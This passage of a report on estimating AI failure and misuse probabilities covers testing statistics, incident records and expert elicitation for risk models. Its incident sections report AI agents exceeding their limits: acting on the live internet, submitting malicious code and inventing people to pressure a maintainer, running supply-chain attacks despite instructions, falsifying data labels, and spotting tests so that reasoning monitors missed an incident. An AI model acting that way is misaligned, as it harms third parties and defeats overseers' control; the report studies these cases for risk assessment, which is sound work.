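|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): every rate is equally likely | 50% | 0.33% |
| Beta(3, 297): a similar agent failed 3 tasks in 300 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Beta(1, 9,999): the rate is probably near 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0097% |

The tests hardly change the estimate in the last row. An assessor who estimates a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 after 300 trials is essentially reporting their starting belief, and a reviewer should ask what that belief is based on.

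### What a strong claim costs

The rule of three also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a million, a system must complete about 3 million independent trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials in total. For 99% confidence, the system must complete about 4.6 million trials without a failure.

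Asking a chatbot three million short questions is affordable, but running three million long agent tasks is far more expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking skills on a simulated company network named Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Three million such runs would cost about $500 million and take about 5,000 years of running time, although many could run in parallel.

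Even one failure per million queries is a high rate for a popular chatbot. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models answer billions of queries a day. At that failure rate, each billion queries would include about 1,000 failures.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers run each of 1,000 prompts 3,000 times and see no failures, they can be confident about those prompts. But for new prompts the sample size is 1,000, not 3 million, so the rule of three gives a bound of 0.3%, about 3,000 times weaker than one in a million.

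Tests and incident records also count only the failures that someone recognises. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that language models can fail in ways that mask the errors in their outputs. If graders notice only 60% of failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n trials with no observed failures is 3/(0.6n), so supporting a claim of one in a million takes 5 million such trials.

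Testers can sometimes stop a test early. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This helps when failures are fairly common, but it cannot reduce the number of failure-free trials needed to show that a failure rate is very low.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Aircraft designers wanted flight-control programs to fail less than once in a billion hours, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argued that testing could not demonstrate this. By the rule of three, a demonstration would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing on 10,000 computers in parallel would still take 34 years.

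Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but their predictions are not accurate enough at rates this low. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply to a tiny number. But experiments had shown that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and measuring how much more often would take about as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate directly.

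Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An assessor who starts with almost no information and sees a system run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running as long again. The same holds for separate trials. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the probability that N further trials all succeed after n clean ones is:

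P(no failure in the next N trials) = (n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

When N equals n, this probability is about one half. To be 99% sure of N deployments without a failure, the assessor would need about 99N clean trials. Littlewood and Strigini argue that no one could know from such evidence that a program is reliable enough, even if it is.

One reply is that assessors usually know something about a system before testing it. A short program with a mathematical proof of correctness deserves more trust than a large untested one. Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this reply, but doubted that good design practices or experience with earlier products could justify enough initial confidence to support claims of a one-in-a-billion failure rate. Their argument is a weaker objection to modest claims. An assessor who only needs a rate below 1 in 1,000, because other safeguards will catch most failures, can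 show this with about 3,000 failure-free trials.

Another reply is to combine different kinds of argument, such as test results and a proof. *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models this approach. In one plausible case, adding a second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third. But in other cases, favourable evidence from a second argument reduced overall confidence, which could happen if a flawless result made people suspect that the tests were faulty.

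*Conservative Bayesian inference* makes the role of prior evidence explicit. Bishop and colleagues set it out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, and the calculation then uses the least favourable starting distribution that agrees with them. Suppose an assessor is θ = 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε = 1 in 10 million, and wants to claim that it is at most b = 1 in a million. In the worst case, the 90% all sits at ε and the other 10% lies just above b. After n clean trials, the confidence in the claim is at least:

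θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% confidence after about 830,000 trials, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. An assessor who starts with only 50% confidence needs about 3.3 million, so in that case the prior belief does not reduce the number of trials needed.

The 90% is hard to justify for a neural network. Nobody has proved what a large language model will do, and Wisakanto and colleagues consider standard mean-time-between-failure calculations insufficient for AI because a system may fail in ways nobody knew about. Limits outside the model are a better source of confidence. If an agent has only a read-only account, the chance that it deletes a database depends on the database's access controls, which are ordinary software with a long record.

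### Forecasting rare outputs

Unlike a flight computer, a language model generates its words at random according to probabilities it computes, so testers can measure how likely a harmful answer was even when the model gave a harmless one. Jones and his co-authors, most of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, use these measurements to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

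Jones and colleagues start with the *elicitation probability* of each query, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails in 1 answer out of 10,000 will usually look safe if testers try it once. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers forecast Q(n), the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds.

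Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, supplies the tail model. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). If the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard shapes for extremes, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest test scores, extends the line to the size of the deployment, and converts the resulting score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

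Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁶. On the line, each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6, then to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. A deployment of 100,000 queries should therefore include one that elicits a harmful answer about once in 2,400 attempts. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

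Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For two Claude models and their base models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the probabilities in the test.

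| Quantity forecast | Typical error, Gumbel tail | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test queries) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The typical errors in the table are the paper's average errors on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors. The Gumbel forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that percentage covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. So the method is usually useful, but its worst forecasts are too inaccurate to rely on. Its errors are less dangerous than those of the log-normal method because it underestimated the highest probability less often, in 34% of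 cases compared with 72%.

For these checks the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because they could compute it with little computing power. In a more realistic check, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tried 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job) and measured how likely each was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest such probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it has tools and a task.

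The forecast assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. This assumption fails if a user invents a better jailbreak or a company adopts the model for a new purpose. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, and their suggestion that the line would extend to billions of queries is still a guess. An assessor could reasonably use such a forecast in an event tree, but only for ordinary users and with a range of at least a factor of ten in either direction.

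### What 122 runs measured

In July 2026, AISI discovered that some of the agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. The agents had to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. Of the 122 runs of the challenge covered in AISI's *Incident Report*, 10 contained unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious attempt, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

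Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The runs used seven models, and the results differed a great deal between them, so 8.2% is not a reliable event tree value for the rate at which AI agents in general exceed their instructions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
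| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled rate of 8.2% is an average weighted by how many runs AISI happened to give each model, and no model in the table has that rate. If Mythos 5 had made up 90% of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol the rest, the same rates for each model would have produced a pooled rate of about 19%. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence about any one of them. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of 30%, higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5.

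The set-ups also varied. AISI used two networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage agents to break the rules, although some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge. A failure rate calculated from these runs therefore partly reflects how often the prompt was faulty.

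The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left accounts and files on GitHub, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Statisticians correct for clustering by reducing the sample size from n to n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of runs in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With invented values of m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 122 runs give about as much information as 44 independent runs, and the pooled interval widens to between 3% and 20%.

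The number of failures depends on what the assessor counts. AISI catalogued 19 actions in the 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, but traced most of them to a single sustained effort by one agent. An assessor should decide before the test whether to count actions, runs or sustained efforts, because picking whichever looks best afterwards could change the failure rate several times over.

### The same models under other conditions

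AISI later tested for this behaviour, again with the classifiers switched off, in simulations that could not affect real systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the older GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on). GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%.

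Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* collects results from other tests that rank the two newest models in the opposite order. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether these models would falsify data labels.

| Tester and behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: goes beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
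| Apollo: falsifies data labels | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| AISI: completes a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Each event tree needs a rate for its own initiating event, because a single figure for "unsanctioned behaviour" would hide the differences between the rows. From the first two rows alone, the new model would seem far safer, and from the last row alone, nearly five times as dangerous, but neither conclusion holds in general.

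Small changes in wording can also change the failure rate. Gooding describes another set of AISI simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. This thirtyfold drop is far larger than the uncertainty from the number of runs (the Wilson intervals are 9.5% to 15.2% and 0.1% to 1.4%).

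Apollo got a similar result. After it explained the harm that false labels could do, the model falsified none in 20,000 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate. Apollo declined to treat its low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it had only three days for testing and the model often identified the scenario as a test. AISI acknowledges that the simulation results have the same weakness.

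OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks. Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra was flagged 34 times for more serious misbehaviour in these simulations, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. These counts are probably the best of these figures for an assessor whose agent does similar work, because the tasks resemble ordinary use. They would be a poor guide to the behaviour of an agent with a difficult hacking task and an open internet connection.

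### What incident records can support

Incident records come from real use, so they avoid some of the artificiality of tests. But they usually lack a denominator. If reported accidents double while usage triples, the accident rate has fallen by a third, and a database that lists only accidents cannot reveal this. The number of reports also depends on how many accidents people notice and disclose:

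failure rate = reported incidents / (number of uses × share of incidents reported)

Suppose a database lists 12 incidents for one kind of agent in a year. If the agents carried out between 10 million and a billion tasks, and people reported between 1% and 50% of the incidents, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 incident in 40 million tasks to 1 in 8,000. Counting the 12 incidents more carefully would not narrow this range.

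A developer can improve its estimates by searching its own records. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the scan had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious.

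An event tree needs separate estimates of how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the model fails when it does. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, but neither is the failure rate of a Claude model. All four incidents occurred in exercises where the prompt wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, and most of the 481 million transcripts probably involved nothing similar. When Anthropic recreated such an exercise, with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

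The large search found all four known incidents, which suggests that it works, but a search with that record could still miss about half of all incidents (the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 47%). Known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones. Detection can fail on the incidents that an assessor most needs to count. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation.

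Public databases depend on people choosing to look for incidents and publish what they find. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the AISI case, which covers 19 actions by two companies' models. An assessor who counted entries would give it the same weight as an entry for one bad chatbot answer. The entry uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout, and it dates the start of the activity to 26 July, a day later than AISI does.

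Incident records often leave it unclear whether an AI system caused harm. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) concerns people who gained access to a restricted model through a contractor. An AI system generated the summary from press coverage. According to the monitor's explanation of its classification, there was a credible potential for harm, but the article described no actual harm. For a real attack, the assessor would also have to ask whether it would have succeeded without AI, since a burglar who looks up a lock on a chatbot might have opened it anyway.

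Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. If one lists 60 incidents, the other lists 50, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 20 = 150, assuming each database found its incidents independently. Together they list 90 different incidents, so about 60 are missing. In practice, both probably rely on the same news stories, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out incidents that nobody reports.

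Incident records are more reliable as evidence that something can happen than as evidence of how often it happens. A single confirmed case is enough to add a scenario to the list, regardless of how many times the system was used. For example, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It added one to its tests after the incidents.

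### When the version changes

Test results and incident records both describe systems that developers soon replace. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy simulation, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Part of the newer models' success may be due to a set-up error that gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. But an assessor who had used the old model's record to estimate the newer models' chance of breaking into such a network would still have been badly wrong. According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

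A new version can also be safer. In Anthropic's recreated exercise, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Keeping all the old evidence after an update assumes that the update changed nothing, but discarding all of it after every update would leave the assessor with very little evidence.

One compromise is to give trials of an earlier version partial weight. Suppose the previous version of an agent passed 3,000 trials without a failure and the new version has passed 300. At full weight, the old trials bring the upper bound on the failure probability down to 3/3,300, or 0.09%. If they count for nothing, the bound is 1%. At a weight of one-tenth, they count as 300 trials and the bound is 0.5%. Someone who knows what the developer changed has to judge the right weight, because the trial counts don't determine it.

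## Estimating probabilities from expert judgement and benchmark scores

The hosting company can give its agent 300 tasks and count the failures, but it has no similar test for how many criminals will use AI to attack its servers next year. When neither tests nor records can supply a number, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. The nuclear industry has long relied on it. Jackson and colleagues see its use for AI partly as a way to make up for the limits of testing. An evaluation measures what a model does under controlled conditions, and someone then has to judge what the results mean for real attackers and defences.

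### Putting questions to experts

The analyst first has to write questions that every expert will interpret the same way. "How likely is a serious breach?" might make one expert think of a single stolen password and another of the loss of every database. A better question is "What is the probability that an outsider will copy the data of at least 100 customers during 2027?" Careful wording reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that experts often disagree about what a question means, even when it concerns a very narrow step.

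The best experts understand both the kind of harm being assessed and how AI systems work, but such people are rare. Jackson and colleagues discuss using superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) as a partial substitute, but it is unclear whether they could judge how much a model helps with one technical step of a cyberattack. The analyst should also ask who declined to take part, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to spend several weeks on a study of its dangers.

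Each expert then answers alone, so that nobody just follows the most senior person. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. For the breach, these might be 1%, 10%, 4% and 80%. The experts then discuss their answers and reasons, and each privately makes a second estimate.

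Finally, the analyst combines the estimates, and the result can depend heavily on the rule used. If three experts answer 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 3.7%, while the median and the geometric mean are both 1%. The arithmetic mean is higher because it depends mostly on the highest estimate. An analyst who chooses the rule after seeing the answers is in effect choosing between these results.

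IDEA is a variant of the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, the experts never meet and answer anonymously. A facilitator circulates a summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds, and it also allows large panels. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Estimates usually move closer together from round to round, but this is weak evidence of greater accuracy, because people also move towards the middle to avoid standing out.

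### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi studies usually weight every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer *calibration questions*, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives the three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across all the questions.

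Let pᵢ be these expected shares, sᵢ the shares the analyst actually finds, and N the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Suppose experts A and B each answer 20 questions. The numbers of true values in A's four intervals are 1, 8, 10 and 1, which gives a score of 0.97. B's counts are 3, 7, 7 and 3, which gives a score of 0.10, because six true values fall in the two outer intervals, where only two were expected.

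An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies C by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. If B stays above the cutoff and has twice A's information score, A gets 82% of the weight and B 18%. Suppose A puts the chance that the hosting company's reviewer approves a wrongly labelled deletion at 40%, and B puts it at 80%. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 60%, and Cooke's weights give 47%.

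Scoring experts on calibration questions rewards them for being right rather than confident or famous, but it depends on finding suitable questions. For AI misuse, an analyst might ask how many ransomware victims paid last quarter, or how many flaws a particular model found in an unpublished test. Someone could answer these well and still be poor at predicting what criminals will do with next year's model. Also, with only twenty questions, even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 13% chance of seeing four or more true values fall outside their 90% ranges.

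### From a benchmark score to a risk estimate

Developers often release new models faster than a panel of experts can assess them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, propose a six-step method to address this problem in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They ask experts how the risk would change if an AI system could solve certain tasks from a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. When a new model comes out, an assessor uses its benchmark score to estimate the risk.

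To select scenarios, the analyst combines types of attacker, target and attack. For cybercrime this gives 560 combinations, so the analyst drops the implausible ones and favours attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to help with. This leaves out most attacks that only AI would make possible, but Murray and colleagues think that is acceptable for a 12-month forecast.

The analyst models each scenario with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The analyst usually splits an attempt into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and estimates the probability of success at each step. Smaller steps are easier to match to a benchmark. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts may imagine a different attack at each step, so that the combined estimate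 describes no attack that could happen. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* raises the opposite concern, that experts asked a broad question will each imagine a different scenario. An analyst can look for both problems by also asking for the overall probability and comparing it with the product of the step probabilities.

The baseline is the risk if attackers made little or no use of AI, and analysts estimate it mainly from past attacks. If 100 criminal groups each attack 20 small firms a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $500,000, the expected damage is 100 × 20 × 0.05 × $500,000, or $50 million a year. An outside expert then reviews the numbers. To test such a review, Murray and colleagues secretly altered 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for those three, and he objected to all three. This is good evidence that he was paying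 attention, though a reviewer who sees a finished model may still adjust its figures too little.

A suitable benchmark is relevant to the scenario, respected by researchers, and hard enough that the best models score well below the maximum. The analyst also needs to be able to rank its tasks by difficulty.

To estimate how AI changes each factor, experts imagine an AI system that can reliably solve every task up to a certain difficulty and usually fails at harder ones. They estimate the factor's value if attackers had full access to that system. Estimates at about five difficulty levels are enough to draw a rough curve. In the ransomware example, an expert might keep the success rate at 5% for an AI that solves only the easiest task and raise it to 8% for one that solves a hard task.

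**Fit distributions and simulate.** The analyst turns each expert's range into a probability distribution and combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random values many times. Probabilities get a beta distribution. Quantities such as the number of attackers get a PERT distribution, which has a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its mean is:

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

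If an expert's distribution runs from 10 to 110 attempts a year and peaks at a best guess of 30, its mean is 40. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would therefore understate the expected damage whenever their ranges extend further above those guesses than below them. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so a pessimist's estimate of the number of attackers is combined with the same pessimist's estimate of the damage.

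Small changes in the factors multiply. Suppose AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts to 30, the success rate to 8% and the cost to $600,000. No factor has risen by more than 60%, but the expected damage is now $173 million a year, about three and a half times the baseline.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. They kept two of about two dozen benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no natural ranking, so a language model ranked the tasks and an expert checked some of them.

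The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, because that scenario alone required each of them to make 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used *simulated experts*, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

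The table shows the modelled change in expected annual damage when attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI systems of October 2025.

| Attack | Attacker | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Amateur | Up, by the largest factor |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three criminals | Up, through more attacks |
| Stealing passwords for sale | One to three criminals | Up |
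| Flooding a website with traffic | Criminal group | Up |
| Ransomware against small firms | Criminal group | Up |
| Ransomware against large firms | Criminal group | Down |
| Sabotage of a regional power utility | Capable state | Up |
| Sabotage of a major power utility | Capable state | Up |
| Espionage against an arms maker | Leading state | Down |

The models gave significantly higher estimates for a future AI that could solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. The estimates did not clearly show AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones. The simulated experts' explanation for phishing was that AI already writes convincing personal emails and gathers information about victims.

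To compare the factors, the researchers divided the increase among them in proportion to the logarithm of each one's growth. In the invented ransomware example, the success rate would account for 38% of the increase, the number of attempts for 33%, and the number of groups and the damage for 15% each. No factor dominated across the nine real models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected fear of the police and lack of infrastructure to limit how often criminals attacked.

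The two decreases are suspicious. The simulated experts argued that current AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and this lowers the mean by itself. Suppose the baseline for some factor runs from 0 to 110 and peaks at 10, so its mean is 25. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps a little might move the peak to 12 but give a range of only 5 to 19. The mean then falls to 12, so the model shows the factor halving even though the expert's best guess rose. An assessor should rule out this effect before reporting that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

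The human panel's estimates of total damage were so uneven that their mean lay above the middle half of the distribution. A few very high estimates can have this effect. For example, if eight experts think damage will double and a ninth thinks it will grow a hundredfold, the mean is a thirteenfold increase, which none of them predicted. As the benchmark tasks got harder, the spread of estimates grew for quantities such as the number of attackers but not for probabilities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

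The researchers also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly did this. One expert's figure for an attacker with AI was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same figure for every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The directions are more useful, although for eight of the nine scenarios they rest on the simulated experts.

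### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark can show that a model can find a certain kind of flaw, but how often criminals will use that ability, and how often they will succeed, also depends on their motives, their money and their victims' defences. The human experts discussed this when they estimated the number of ransomware groups. Some argued that the hardest part of entering the business is winning other criminals' trust. LockBit, a group that rents out ransomware, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, an obstacle that coding ability does not remove. Many of the experts also found it hard to say what a puzzle score implied about negotiating a ransom.

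The method also assumes that a model that solves one task can solve all the easier ones, which the study's own data contradict. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, given three tries at each. The researchers had ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They added up the five ranks, which gives 113. The numbers 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved two of those, plus three much harder ones. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of an AI system with quite different abilities from the one that was tested.

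The models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI system's abilities, whatever safeguards its developer has added. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets such access. That probability should apply only to the increase over the baseline, because attackers without AI still attack. In the invented example, if 30% of groups can get around the safeguards and those groups are otherwise typical, the expected damage is $50 million + 0.3 × $123 million, or about $87 million a year. The estimates also leave out any improvement in defences.

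Benchmarks also become less useful as AI systems improve. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the tasks that its developer ran. AI systems have become much better at hacking since then, so Cybench is probably saturated, meaning that the best systems solve nearly everything in it. Once a system solves the hardest task, the estimated risk stops rising, even if later systems are more capable. An assessor should therefore check current scores on both benchmarks before using the nine risk models. AISI's Zero Energy simulation resembles a real attack more closely, but it no longer distinguishes between the best systems either. Replacing a saturated benchmark requires asking the experts new questions.

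The baseline also goes out of date. Jackson and colleagues point out that as criminals adopt AI undetected, it becomes harder to measure how often attacks succeed without it. An assessor who uses next year's attack statistics as the baseline would count some of AI's effect twice.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* applied the same approach to biological weapons, surveying 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

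The fivefold increase in estimated risk may not be due to the virology test alone, because the condition included other abilities. If models had all of them by 2028, AI would also have advanced quickly in general. An expert may have raised the estimate for that reason, without thinking that the skill measured by the test would cause many epidemics. To isolate the test's effect, the researchers would have to ask for two estimates under conditions that differ only in whether models pass it.

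### Language models as simulated experts

Murray and colleagues say that one risk model can take human experts up to a month of part-time work, and nine models with several capability levels need thousands of estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that language models could make elicitation cheap enough to use widely and fast enough to keep up with new threats, because they have absorbed a great deal of technical writing and can explain their estimates. An assessor can also rerun a simulated expert panel with one assumption changed, which few human experts would agree to.

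Of the nine scenarios, only the ransomware one has estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the totals can differ widely even when most of the probabilities are close. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 0.3³, or less than 3%, of the human figure. The humans predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

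This doesn't show that the humans were right. In earlier tests by the same team, the simulated experts agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts, so human groups differ as well. But the simulated experts were sometimes inconsistent, predicting less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the prompt said it could also solve all the easier ones. The researchers suggest that the ranking of the tasks may partly explain this.

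The five personas also agreed with one another more than the humans did, as one would expect when a single model plays all five. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, the five personas would count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent experts under the clustering formula for test runs. Adding more personas would hardly help. Using models from several developers might help, as long as they had not all been trained on the same security reports.

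Jackson and colleagues cite research which found that language models' estimates were biased towards well-documented situations and differed from model to model. The bias is a particular problem for AI risk, where the most important cases may have no precedent. There is also no record of AI-assisted catastrophes to check the estimates against. Agreement with human experts is a poor substitute, since the models and the experts may have learned from the same reports and made the same mistake.

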